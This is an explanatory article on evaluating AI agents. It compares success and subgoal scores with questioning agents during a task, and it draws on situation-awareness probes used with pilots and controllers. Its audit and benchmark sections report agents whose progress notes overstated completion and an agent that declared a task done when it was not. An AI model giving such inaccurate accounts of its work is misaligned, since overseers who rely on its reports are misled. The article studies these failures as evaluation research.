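# Questioning AI agents during a task, compared with measuring what they complete

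## What success scores and questions each tell us about an agent

An AI agent is a system that acts in steps and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that reads the record of the task so far and writes out what to do next. Agents play text games, navigate websites, change customers' bookings and repair software. Researchers can evaluate an agent by measuring what it completes or by questioning it, during the task or just after, about its surroundings, goal and progress. Psychologists have long paused flight simulators to question pilots similarly and measure their situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around them, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Measuring what an agent completes and questioning it can give conflicting results for the same attempt.

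### A box in a locked storeroom

Suppose an agent moves through a small house by typing commands and reading short descriptions of what is in view. It starts in the hall and is told to bring a box back there. The box is in a storeroom at the end of a corridor, and the agent can see it through a glass pane in the storeroom door when it walks up. The door is locked, so the agent must first find the key, which is in a kitchen drawer.

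The house is the agent's *environment*, meaning whatever the agent acts on, such as a game world, a website, a customer database or a codebase. The *goal* is the condition that must hold when the agent stops, which in this example is that the box is in the hall. A *run* is one attempt, from the instruction to the last action, and researchers record it as a sequence of observations and actions. Other names are also common. For example, the AI company Anthropic calls an attempt a trial and its complete record a transcript, trace or trajectory.

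The program that simulates the house always has a full description of it, but the agent sees only part. The rest is *hidden state*. The key is hidden until the agent opens the drawer, and a locked door looks like an unlocked one until the agent tries it. Agents never see some hidden state directly. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), agents reorder stock for 26 simulated weeks while six hidden factors change, and they have to infer changes such as a shift in demand from noisy weekly signs.

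### What a result records

The *success rate* is the share of runs that end with the goal achieved. If the agent brings the box back in seven runs out of ten, its success rate is 70%. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes task completion as still the predominant measure, though one that gives limited insight into failures. The survey also lists two measures for repeated attempts: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If runs are independent, an agent with a 70% success rate has a 97% chance of bringing the box back at least once in three attempts, and a 34% chance of doing so in all three.

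Designers can also give partial credit. Before the run, they set *subgoals*, which are intermediate states that a program can check. The storeroom task has three: the agent holds the key, the door is unlocked, and the box is in the hall. The *progress rate* is the share of subgoals a run achieves, so a run that ends with the door open and the box still inside has a progress rate of two thirds.

Success scores don't depend on why an agent acted as it did. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave question-answering agents a limit of eight actions and a search tool that sometimes returned nothing useful. One version of the prompt stated the limit and showed a counter. In another version, the surrounding software forced an answer once the agent had judged five results in a row useless. The small model Qwen3-8B averaged 46.4% success with the counter and 47.4%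 with the forced answer. When the researchers doubled the limit, small models with the counter answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made about twice as many searches on a failing tool, with no gain in success. With the forced answer, the stopping point didn't change. The two versions had scored nearly the same even though agents with the counter were waiting for the deadline and the others were stopped by a rule about the search results.

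### Putting questions to the agent

A *probe* is a question an investigator asks to find out what the agent believes, not to help it with the task. In the storeroom, the investigator could ask where the box is, whether the door is locked, and what remains to be done. The agent's reply is its *reported belief*. The investigator needs an *answer key* to mark the reply, and the right answers change during the run.

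| Point in the run | Subgoals achieved | Where is the box? | Is the door locked? | What remains to be done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first action | 0 of 3 | cannot know yet | cannot know yet | find the box, bring it to the hall |
| After trying the storeroom door | 0 of 3 | in the storeroom | yes | get the key, unlock the door, bring the box |
| After taking the key | 1 of 3 | in the storeroom | yes | unlock the door, bring the box |
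| After unlocking the door | 2 of 3 | in the storeroom | no | bring the box |
| After putting the box down | 3 of 3 | in the hall | no | nothing |

By the time the agent has tried the door, it has learned where the box is and that it needs a key. Its subgoal score is still zero, but its answers to the questions show what it has learned.

Two of the three questions would be unfair before the agent's first action. A question is *answerable* only if the agent has seen enough in this run to know the answer. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) quizzes agents about text games with rooms, locks and keys, much like this one, and gives every question a prerequisite. For example, a question about an apple in the kitchen is answerable only if the agent has reached the kitchen. Without that check, we couldn't tell an agent that never explored from one that explored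 and forgot.

Two other practices are easy to confuse with a probe. One is changing the task partway through. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupt web-navigation agents with added, revised or retracted requirements, whereas a probe leaves the task as it was. The other is decoding what an agent represents from activity inside its network. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, use both questioning and decoding, which they call report-based and representation-based probes. Unlike questioning, decoding requires access to the network.

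### Four combinations of answer and result

| Answers | Result | What happens in the storeroom | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Success | The agent reports the locked door, fetches the key and brings the box | Understanding |
| Wrong | Success | The agent reports that the box is in the kitchen, but goes from drawer to storeroom to hall as it did in similar houses | Luck or a memorised routine |
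| Right | Failure | The agent answers everything correctly, then opens kitchen cupboards until its actions run out | Poor execution |
| Wrong | Failure | The agent reports that nothing remains to be done and stops in the corridor | Misunderstanding |

A memorised routine can earn a very high score. ALFWorld is a widely used set of household text games, with tasks such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that visits places such as cabinets and shelves in a fixed order, based on where that kind of object lay in the training games. At each stop, it checks only whether the object is there. The script solved all 134 unseen games. The expert program that ships with ALFWorld solves 90.3%.

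They then took a trained agent that solves 91.8% of those games and blanked out every description of its surroundings. It still solved 74.6%. The agent could still learn about the room from ALFWorld's list of permitted actions, which includes taking a bowl from a cabinet only when the bowl is there. When they kept the descriptions blank and also added impossible actions to the list, success fell to 23.9%. So the agent needed some information about the room, but the ordinary success rate did not show how little it needed or where that information came from.

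An agent may also answer a question wrongly and still succeed because the fact did not matter. For example, an agent carrying the key towards the storeroom can wrongly report that the door is unlocked and still be walking the right way. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) compared answers with single decisions instead of whole runs. They gave a model the history of a run, asked it factual questions, and separately asked it to pick the next action. Among their six most accurate systems, the action was right in 62 to 70% of the cases where at least one factual answer was wrong. They caution that a right action alongside a wrong answer does not show that the system used a shortcut.

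*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) shows that an agent can answer correctly about a task and still act wrongly. Researchers asked an agent to confirm a step that it had already finished. In 91 of 248 cases, the agent booked the step again, and 78 of those 91 replies stated that the step was complete. The agent had written out a new booking line as a receipt.

Before blaming execution, though, an investigator has to check that the questions covered what the action required. The three storeroom questions leave out the key, so an agent could answer them all correctly and still wander because it has lost track of where the key is. Li and colleagues propose checking for such gaps without an agent, by collecting every situation that shares the same correct answers and looking for one action that is right in all of them. Suppose the agent has seen the key in a kitchen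 drawer in one house and in a bedroom drawer in another. The correct answers to the three questions are the same in both houses but the right next step differs, so those answers don't determine what to do. A fourth question, about where the key is, would fix this. For the same reason, correct answers and a success together show only that the agent was right about what the investigator asked.

An agent's misunderstanding is easiest to see when it ends the run. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a telecom agent on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, that declared its job done with the connection at 27.5 Mbps when the task required at least 200. In other failed runs, a wrong answer may have had nothing to do with the failure. In another of the paper's runs, the model GPT-5.5 succeeded even though both of its mid-task progress reports named a stage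 that the task had already passed. The paper concludes that neither the accuracy of reports nor final success can substitute for the other.

### Choices behind a probe

An investigator questioning an agent has to decide when to ask, what to ask about, how to score the reply, and whether to keep the exchange in the agent's context afterwards.

Liu and colleagues ask their questions after the agent has finished its tasks. The questions cannot disturb the work, but they don't show when a mistake happened. In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) stops an agent every three actions as it explores a program and asks for a map of the program so far. Zhang and colleagues ask after every search result. In the storeroom, a quiz at the end might show that an agent believes the door was always open. Only questions during the task can show whether the agent noticed the lock and then lost track of it,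 or never noticed it.

An investigator can ask an agent about its environment, such as whether its last action worked, where it is, and what it is holding. Questions can also be about the goal and the progress towards it. Wang and colleagues, for example, ask which of four stages a task has reached. Where several agents work together, an investigator can ask one about another, for instance whether the partner who carries the key knows that the door is locked. Zhang and colleagues also ask the agent to estimate its probability of success if it continues and if it answers now.

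Agents' answers are easiest to mark in simulated worlds, because the program that builds the world can list what is true in it. Wang and colleagues replay the conversation up to the question in a fresh copy of the environment and determine the stage from it before looking at the agent's report. The environment's state doesn't show whether an agent is still gathering information or is ready to act, so they accept either answer until the state first changes. Answer keys can also be wrong. Li and colleagues found 303 records in which several pieces of furniture shared one simulator location and the piece in the key was not the one in the text. Four strong models gave the name in the text 98 to 99% of the time and were marked wrong. No recorded state contains an agent's chances of success, so Zhang and colleagues compare the agent's stated probabilities with both how the run ended and what happened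 when they made the agent answer from the same point.

A question can still affect the agent through its *context*, the text that the model reads before each action. If the question stays there, it can act as a hint. For example, an agent that is asked whether a door is locked may change course to try the handle. A change in behaviour caused by questioning is called *reactivity*. Li and colleagues got some indication of its size by placing their factual questions, without answers, before the request for the next action. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 3.0 points for most of the fast models and by 5.4 points for one. Some of the smaller gains were indistinguishable from zero. Sapunov's questions use none of the agent's 20 actions, so the agent doesn't have to choose between exploring and reporting. But keeping the maps in context helped some models and not others, so a question can alter the run even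 if it uses no actions.

A *forked probe* avoids this. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copy a long coding session at a chosen step, put the question to the copy, record the reply and discard the copy, while the original session continues without the question or reply. They use questions such as which programming language the assistant likes best to find out whether its manner drifts over hours of work, and they could ask at 12 points in a session of 9,643 steps without one question affecting the next. However, the original agent never gives the answer, so the answer can't affect its later actions. This would not suit Wang and colleagues, who study progress reports of the kind that software uses to decide whether an agent should carry on. On τ²-bench, they require the agent to end every message to the customer with a stage label, which stays in the conversation.

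## Web and household agents scored by subgoals

In most evaluations of agents, a program checks the environment, such as a shop's order records or a simulated kitchen, against conditions the designers wrote before the run. Nobody questions the agent, and its beliefs about its own progress don't affect the score.

### Three scores for two failed runs

Suppose a web agent must order a blue mug, with gift wrapping, for delivery to a new address. The designers set four subgoals: the mug is in the order, gift wrapping is on, the new address is on the order, and the shop has accepted the order. The agent may take five actions. In run A, its first three actions achieve the first three subgoals, and it spends the other two scrolling up and down. Run B begins the same way, but the fourth action turns gift wrapping off and the fifth changes nothing.

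Progress after action *t* is the share of subgoals that hold at that moment:

P(t) = subgoals that hold after action t ÷ all subgoals

| Action | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(t) in run A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| P(t) in run B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Neither run places the order, so the success rate is zero:

Success rate = runs that achieve the goal ÷ all runs = 0 ÷ 2 = 0%

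The progress rate, in its original form, is the highest value that P(t) reaches:

Progress rate = max P(t) = 0.75 for run A and 0.75 for run B

Run B loses nothing for switching off the wrapping, because the maximum keeps its best moment. The area under the progress curve can register the loss. Ding, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *SkillGen*, join the values of P(t) with straight lines, measure the area underneath, and divide by the number of actions *n*:

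Area = (1/n) × the sum, for t = 1 to n, of [P(t−1) + P(t)] ÷ 2

Run A: (0.125 + 0.375 + 0.625 + 0.75 + 0.75) ÷ 5 = 0.525

Run B: (0.125 + 0.375 + 0.625 + 0.625 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.45

If the curve plots the best progress so far instead of current progress, the two runs tie again at 0.525. The area also depends on speed. An agent that achieved its third subgoal only on its fifth action, and kept all three, would score 0.425, which is less than run B, which ended with two subgoals in place.

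*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the progress rate for nine sets of household, game, web and tool-use tasks. The weakest models tested rarely finished a task, so their success rates barely differed. Llama2-13b succeeded in 2.1% of tasks and Mistral-7b in 3.9%, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. To check the measure, four of the researchers rated how far each of 60 runs had got in eight of the task sets, without seeing the automatic scores. The correlation between their ratings and the progress rate was above 0.95 in every set. However, the raters had helped design the measure, so it may not match other people's idea of progress as closely.

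Later definitions give different scores when an agent undoes its work. Suppose run B had a sixth action and used it to place the order without gift wrapping. Each of the four subgoals has held at some point. The formulas of Ding and colleagues count a subgoal if the agent achieved it at any step, so this run gets full progress and counts as a success, although the mug will arrive unwrapped. Ma and colleagues use the highest number of subgoals that held at the same time, which is still three out of four.

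Early progress isn't always better, either. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, give the example of booking a trip, where it doesn't matter whether the agent reserves the flight or the hotel first. For such tasks they propose progress per turn, the final progress divided by the number of conversational turns needed to reach it. Two agents in their tests both scored 0.20 on this measure when they searched for a user's reminder, but their areas were 0.88 and 0.61. The agent with the larger area, running on Mistral Nemo, used its tools at once and asked for clarification afterwards, while the one running on GPT-5 asked first. Scoring by area alone would have penalized GPT-5 for checking what the user wanted.

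### A human audit of 165 web tasks

These formulas all depend on correct judgments of whether each subgoal, or the whole task, is complete. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judgments are correct in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on reproducible websites, including a shop, a discussion forum, a map and the software-development site GitLab. An automatic evaluator passes or fails each run by checking, for example, the final answer or the state of the site.

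The researchers ran GPT-5.5 in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions and with or without a written guide to the sites' procedures. After every action, the surrounding software prompted the model to write notes on the intended action, the result and its progress. People then reviewed every run that the evaluator had marked as failed.

Annotators split each instruction into conditions that they could check in the environment, using the wording of the task and its existing evaluation rule. The conditions counted equally unless the task set explicit weights. After each action, the annotators marked which conditions held and recorded their evidence, and they treated a condition as unmet if the evidence was missing or ambiguous. They scored each action by the change in progress:

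Δ(t) = P(t) − P(t−1)

A negative value is a regression, which can happen when an agent overwrites a correct entry or leaves a page it needed. The fourth action of run B above would score −0.25. The researchers recorded the highest progress so far separately, so that a later mistake couldn't hide that an agent had once completed the task. They also counted the actions an agent took after completing every subgoal, excluding the one it needed to answer or stop.

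Reviewers looked first at the state of the environment, then at screenshots from before and after each action, then at whether the action had executed, and then at the final answer. The agent's own notes came last and could never override the other evidence. Gan and colleagues adopted this rule because in failed runs the agent sometimes wrote in its notes that it was nearly done when a click had not registered or it had not saved a form. In one task, the agent had to produce a sales report for February. It entered the right dates and stopped without running the report, but recorded substantial progress in its notes.

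The numbers support the rule. In the setting with the most successes, 102 runs still counted as failures after review. The notes gave completion as at least 80% in 18 of these runs and 100% in seven. The reviewers could analyse 40 failures in which the agent had used up all its actions. None of these runs reached 100% verified progress at any point, and the highest verified progress in each run averaged 56.2%. The notes did help reviewers work out what the agent had been trying to do and where to look for evidence.

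The automatic evaluator also made mistakes. Across the four settings, reviewers found 47 runs that it had marked as failures even though they did what the user asked.

| Setting | Successes according to the evaluator | Successes after review | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guide | 49 of 165 | 58 of 165 | 9 |
| 15 actions, with guide | 49 of 165 | 61 of 165 | 12 |
| 25 actions, no guide | 43 of 165 | 57 of 165 | 14 |
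| 25 actions, with guide | 51 of 165 | 63 of 165 | 12 |

The corrections raised success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The evaluator had missed 15.5% to 24.6% of the real successes, depending on the setting. Some agents had given a correct answer in a format that the evaluator didn't accept. Others had made correct changes to the website that the final check didn't detect, or had reached a valid result and then stopped in the wrong way.

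Errors of this size can change a comparison. With 15 actions, the evaluator found no difference between agents with and without the guide, but the reviewers found a three-task advantage for the guide. With 25 actions, the evaluator found an eight-task advantage and the reviewers found a six-task one. Neither of the corrected differences is statistically significant, and each setting had only one run per task. The totals also don't show how often the two agents solved different tasks. With 25 actions, the guide's net gain of six is the difference between 20 tasks that only the agent with the guide solved and 14 that only the agent without it solved.

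Reviewers audited only the runs that the evaluator had marked as failures, so any run it had wrongly accepted still counts as a success. The 47 cases measure how often the evaluator rejected good work, but its overall accuracy remains unknown.

### Deciding that a subgoal is complete

Human review of every action is slow, so most benchmarks use programs or language models to recognise subgoals. In a simulator, a program can do much of this. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that direct one to three simulated robots in jobs such as doing laundry, making coffee and clearing a table. The agent chooses skills, such as taking or putting down an object, and the simulator carries them out. Programs then check the objects' positions and states and, where order matters, the log of actions.

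In MAGMA-Bench, the user may give instructions during the run, but the designers fix the whole list of subgoals beforehand. For example, if the user will tell the agent to stop clearing the table, make coffee, and then finish clearing, the designers list the first part of the clearing, then the coffee, then the rest of the clearing. The score, called goal completion, is the share of required subgoals that the agent completed, averaged over runs. Because the list is fixed, the total is the same for every agent, and an agent that stalls early can lose credit for work that nobody has asked it to do yet.

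Goal completion measures how close failed runs came to finishing the task. Bernat and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of similar tasks and tested it on tasks of increasing length.

| Skill uses needed | Success rate | Goal completion | Implied goal completion in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 72.7% | 80.4% | 28% |
| 16–30 | 39.3% | 66.6% | 45% |
| 31–45 | 32.4% | 52.7% | 30% |
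| 46–65 | 30.0% | 53.4% | 33% |
| 66–90 | 21.9% | 37.2% | 20% |

The last column follows from the other two if every successful run completed all its subgoals. Success rates fell steadily as jobs got longer, but failed runs on jobs of 16 to 30 steps had completed a larger share of the work than failed runs on the shortest jobs. Splitting interrupted jobs can also reveal a specific weakness. In jobs with several robots, the trained model completed none of the 12 interrupted tasks it had to resume, while GPT-6.1 Sol completed 12 of 21.

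Some MAGMA-Bench tasks require the agent to answer a question, such as how many objects are in storage. A program can't easily mark free text, so a language model compares the answer with a rule written for that task. Rejected answers made up 19.6% of failures by GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.2% of failures by Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2. Many of the wrong verdicts that the WebArena-Lite audit found were on answers like these, so they are an obvious place to check the language model's marking.

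Chong and colleagues use a language model for all of the scoring. In their framework, called TED after the title of their paper, they write each subgoal as a sentence called a grading note, such as "Agent should enable Wifi." A judge model, GPT-4.1, reads the note and a transcript of the conversation and the agent's tool calls, then returns one if the agent achieved the subgoal and zero if it didn't. Evaluators can therefore score agents in very different domains without writing a checking program for each domain or accessing the underlying databases.

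The judge doesn't always give the same verdict twice, so the researchers run it several times and take the majority. They also plot the variation. In one airline task, most of the agent's 20 runs fell into two groups, with average progress of 0.6 and 0.4, and the judge's verdicts never varied within those groups, though they varied considerably in two other runs. Chong and colleagues interpret the lack of variation as high confidence. But a judge that misreads a grading note the same way every time will also show no variation, and a majority vote can't correct it. Only a comparison with human verdicts or the environment's records would expose this error.

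Where several agents work together, there is also the matter of who achieved the subgoal. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, have a language model watch teams that write research proposals, program, or build structures in the game Minecraft. The model records each milestone that the team reaches and which agents contributed. If agent *j* contributed to n(j) of M milestones, its score is n(j) ÷ M, and the team's score is the average over its N agents:

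Team score = [n(1) + n(2) + … + n(N)] ÷ (N × M)

Suppose a team of two reaches all four of its milestones. One agent contributes to three and the other to the remaining one, so their scores are 75% and 25%, and the team's score is 50%. If both agents had contributed to every milestone, the team would have scored 100%. The team score therefore depends on how widely the agents shared the work as well as on how much they completed.

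When Zhu and colleagues increased research teams from one agent to three, five and seven, the team score fell. They attribute this to the growing complexity of collaboration, but the score's formula alone could produce such a fall. If each milestone has a single contributor, a team that reaches all of them scores 100% with one agent, 33% with three, 20% with five and 14% with seven. The separate score for the quality of the final proposal rose gradually as teams grew from one agent to three.

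### What a subgoal score leaves open

Subgoals distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that never started, and they help narrow down where a run went wrong. If a mug order has the address on it but the shop never accepted the order, the run failed somewhere between those two steps. The reliability of this diagnosis depends first on whether the designers of the subgoals anticipated the agent's route.

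Ma and colleagues divide the task of cleaning an egg and putting it in the microwave into four subgoals, beginning with opening the fridge. If there were another egg on the counter, an agent could complete the task without earning credit for the fridge. To prevent this, the researchers edited about 5% of their problems so that only one sequence of subgoals led to the goal, though they point out that agents can still take detours between subgoals. The edits make the scores fair within the benchmark but remove tasks with several good solutions, which are common outside it.

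In their database tasks, they went further and accepted a correct answer only if the agent had looked it up in the intended way, so that a model couldn't earn credit by remembering the answer. Zhu and colleagues used broader milestones. A research team could reach one either by answering five key questions about its proposal or by improving an earlier set of answers. However, broader milestones make the score depend more on the model that judges them.

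Scores also depend on how finely the designers divide the task. Run A scored 75% for completing three of four subgoals. If the designers had divided the last one into opening the checkout page, choosing a payment method and confirming the order, the same run would have scored 50%.

People and models divide tasks differently. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared plans for 104 tasks on live websites. Plans based on human annotations averaged 3.04 subgoals, and GPT-5 nano's plans in ordinary language averaged 5.51. The model's plans matched 60.6% of the human steps directly and broke another 29.5% into smaller ones. Of the model's steps, 29.4% had no human counterpart. These percentages are approximate because a language model did the matching. The difference in length alone would change many progress rates, so two agents' scores are comparable only if both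 were scored on the same list of subgoals.

Even a careful list of subgoals leaves necessary steps without credit. Ding and colleagues describe a household task in which the agent must heat an apple and put it on the countertop. Taking the apple, heating it and putting it down each earn a third of the total. Walking to the microwave, opening it and putting the apple inside earn nothing, so an agent that fails just before pressing the button scores the same as one that picks up the apple and does nothing more. To address this, the researchers pass some of the credit for each subgoal back to the actions that usually come before it. They use this redistributed credit to choose helpful examples for the agent's prompt, but leave the progress rate unchanged.

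Researchers have tried several ways to find out why an agent missed a subgoal, since the miss alone doesn't show the reason. Gan and colleagues had reviewers find the first error that materially reduced the agent's chance of success. In 32 of the 102 failures in the best setting, that error was scrolling up and down without learning anything new. In 13 the agent ran out of actions before it reached the right page, in another 13 it answered before it had the evidence, and in eight it left a form or edit unfinished.

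Chong and colleagues automate the search with a model that reads the judge's explanations for subgoals that the agent missed or the judge scored inconsistently, then groups similar errors. In one run, the model found that the agent had never called the booking tool because it had invented a price of $2,613, which was higher than the real price. When the researchers added descriptions of errors like this to the agents' instructions, some scores rose by as much as 8 to 10%.

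Aghzal and colleagues instead run an experiment in which they give the agent a correct list of subgoals, so any remaining failures must come from carrying them out. For the three small models they tested, carrying out steps in the browser was a bigger obstacle than planning them.

All three methods work from what the agent did and wrote, and the same conduct can have different causes. The agent that entered the February dates and stopped may have believed that the report had already run, or it may have forgotten that it needed to run one. Its subgoal score and a reviewer's label of "incomplete form" would be the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. In the first case, the agent needs to check the results of its actions, and in the second, it needs to remember what the task requires. An investigator could have distinguished the two by asking the agent, just before it stopped, whether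 the report had run and whether the task required it.

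## Pilots and controllers questioned in a paused simulator

Aviation researchers had the same difficulty with people. A pilot who flies towards high ground may not have seen it, may have misjudged its height, or may have seen it and turned too late, and the aircraft's track can look similar in each case. In the 1980s the engineer Mica Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to tell these cases apart, and the aircraft manufacturer Northrop published it as a report in 1987. The investigator stops the simulator without warning, blanks the screens, and asks the pilot what is happening. Researchers have since used SAGAT with air traffic controllers, drivers, soldiers and nursing students.

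### Three levels of awareness

Flight instructors have long believed that pilots fly well when they have "the big picture" and make mistakes when part of it is missing or wrong. *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions* (Uhlarik and Comerford, 2002) traces research on situation awareness to this idea. Endsley's definition, the most widely cited, divides situation awareness into perception (Level 1), comprehension (Level 2) and projection (Level 3).

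Uhlarik and Comerford illustrate the levels with a pilot approaching hazardous terrain. The pilot reaches Level 1 by seeing the terrain, Level 2 by recognising that it is dangerous, and Level 3 by working out when the aircraft would hit it and when to manoeuvre. An investigator who paused that flight might ask:

| Level | Sample question | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | How high is the ground two miles ahead? | The simulator's terrain map |
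| 2. Comprehension | Is any ground on your present course higher than you are? | The terrain map and the aircraft's recorded altitude |
| 3. Projection | If you hold this course and altitude, how soon must you climb? | An expert's judgment, or the simulator run forward |

A pilot could answer the first question correctly and the second wrongly, for example if they knew the height of the ridge but had lost track of the aircraft's altitude.

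Endsley limits awareness to what a person knows at a given moment. She excludes the looking and reasoning that produced the knowledge, so a pilot gets the same credit for spotting a ridge through the window as for reading it off a display. She also limits awareness to things that change. When she and a colleague listed what an air traffic controller must know, they included the current positions of aircraft but left out the number of airports in the sector.

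Adams, Tenney and Pew do not accept the first restriction. They describe awareness as a cycle in which what a pilot knows directs where the pilot looks, and what the pilot sees changes what the pilot knows. For them awareness is a process as well as a product, so a pause can capture at best one moment of it.

### How a freeze works

Endsley described her procedure in the conference proceedings *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). Most of the work is preparation. The investigator analyses the job, lists everything the operator needs to know at each of the three levels, and writes questions to cover the list. Participants then practise, usually with three to five freezes, until they are comfortable with the questions. They should do their task as they normally would and treat the questions as secondary.

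The simulator freezes at random times. In earlier studies, freezes came at set times or coincided with particular events, so participants worked out the pattern and could prepare. Endsley's informal rule was to wait three to five minutes before the first freeze, so that participants had time to understand the situation, and at least a minute between freezes.

During a freeze, the simulation halts and the screens go blank. People working together all stop at the same time and are not allowed to talk. Each participant answers a random selection from the full list of questions. Endsley encourages guessing, because people also rely on experience and default assumptions when they make real decisions. After a fixed time, the simulation resumes whether or not participants have finished. Two-minute stops caused no difficulty in her studies.

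The simulator's computer records the true values at the moment of the freeze. It may not be able to answer questions about meaning or the future, so an expert with access to all the information supplies the correct answers to those. An answer is correct if it falls within a set tolerance. If the tolerance for groundspeed is 10 mph and the aircraft is flying at 400 mph, 393 is correct and 380 is wrong. Questions the participant skipped are marked wrong, and questions that weren't asked are left out of the score.

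Investigators usually want to compare conditions, such as two cockpit displays. Endsley has found that 30 to 60 answers per question are enough for each display. Suppose pilots using an old display know their speed in 35 of 50 freezes and the height of the ground in 40 of 50. With a new display, they know their speed in 45 and the height of the ground in 30. The total is 75 out of 100 for both displays, but the new one has left pilots better informed about speed and worse informed about terrain. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, advises against combining scores across levels or freezes. It also recommends at least two or three freezes per scenario, with about 10 to 15 questions in each.

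The answer key reflects perfect knowledge, which no operator has. In Garland and Endsley's proceedings, Charles Billings builds on a distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Attainable awareness is what a perfect observer could know from the available information. If operators know less than that, the fault may lie in their training or in how the displays present the information. If even attainable awareness is inadequate, more training will not help, because operators never received the information they needed.

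Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø describe a version for nuclear control rooms in the same volume. Their Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory, or SACRI, has 105 questions, which cover the recent past, the present and the next few minutes for each of 35 measurements, such as the water level in the pressuriser. Operators say only whether a value has risen, fallen or stayed the same. At each freeze, a computer picks 12 questions, and the investigators count both the changes an operator missed and the reported changes that had not occurred. The second count matters because an operator could catch every rise by answering "increase" to every question.

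SACRI scores fell after the investigators introduced a fault, and a licensed crew scored higher than unlicensed staff. Unexpectedly, the average score of the three most knowledgeable of six participants fell from 0.81 to 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect, after a frozen list of alarms began updating again. Collier and Follesø suggest that the live list, on top of a graphical overview, gave them too much to take in. With only three people, this result needs follow-up, but a record of who shut down the reactor correctly would not have shown the drop.

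### Questions with the screens on, and ratings afterwards

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) lets controllers keep working with their displays visible. A telephone rings, and the time the controller takes to pick it up indicates workload. The caller then asks a question, such as which of two aircraft is higher, and times the reply. Faster correct answers indicate better awareness. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) tried SPAM on air traffic control instructors, alongside three other measures: SAGAT, a self-rating, and a test of whether the instructors noticed errors planted in the traffic.

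SPAM uses a different definition of awareness, one that includes knowing where to find information. Controllers don't need to memorise every altitude when the screen shows it. A controller who knows the answer replies at once, one who knows where to look replies almost as quickly, and one who has lost track of the situation takes longer because they have to search. SPAM is one of a group of real-time probe methods, in which investigators question people while they work. A colleague playing a part in the scenario can also ask the questions in ordinary conversation.

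Self-ratings need no questions about the situation at all. In the most popular, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate ten aspects of the trial from 1 to 7 after it has ended, including how complex the situation was, how much spare mental capacity they had and how good their information was. The ratings form three sums, for understanding, demand on attention and supply of attention:

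SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

SART is inexpensive, quick and works for any job. But none of the ratings refers to a particular aircraft or hill, so they can't be marked right or wrong. A pilot who never noticed a ridge may remember an easy flight with attention to spare, and the formula turns that into a high score. People also tend to rate their awareness more favourably when they have just succeeded.

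### Three measures on one planning task

Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, gave each of 20 students a SAGAT-style test, SART and an interview. Each student played a military commander who received reports from simulated agents in the field and had to mark a map of the university campus with tall buildings, routes, sensitive and hostile areas, and events such as a sniper or a fire. The researchers measured performance by comparing each finished map with an expert's, which had 25 markers, and the students averaged 85.4%.

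The task stopped at random moments so that students could answer questions at each level. They were asked, for example, about the number and location of helicopters (Level 1), where it would be hardest to evacuate civilians (Level 2), and possible routes to target areas (Level 3). Students averaged 11.35 out of 24 points, with scores from 5 to 19. In the interviews after the task, the researchers asked about goals, cues and decisions. They then linked keywords from the replies into a network and compared it with an expert's network.

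Only scores on the freeze questions (SAGAT) were related to performance. Total SAGAT scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the accuracy of the map, and Level 2 scores had a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Neither SART nor the interview correlated significantly with performance, and no two of the three measures correlated significantly with each other. Salmon and colleagues conclude that the three methods measured different things.

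The result is weaker evidence for SAGAT than it seems. The students had to make a correct picture of who and what was where, and several of the freeze questions asked for parts of that picture, so the correlation is close to one between two tests of the same knowledge. With 20 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85. The study also provides almost no evidence about projection, because no student scored more than one point at Level 3. Salmon and colleagues recommend SAGAT for stable tasks in which investigators can list beforehand what people need to know, and suggest other methods where they can't.

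An earlier comparison that they review had a different outcome. Endsley, Sollenberger and Stein questioned controllers who used a traditional and an enhanced display. SAGAT detected a difference between the displays, but SART and real-time probes didn't. Total SAGAT scores didn't correlate significantly with the controllers' performance, though answers to some individual questions did.

### Sensitivity and predictiveness across many studies

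The two comparisons concern different properties of a measure. A measure is *sensitive* if it detects a difference in awareness where researchers have reason to expect one, such as between novices and experts or between a cluttered display and a clear one. If ten studies each set up such a contrast and the measure detects it in nine, its sensitivity is 90%. A measure is *predictive* if people who score higher on it also perform better.

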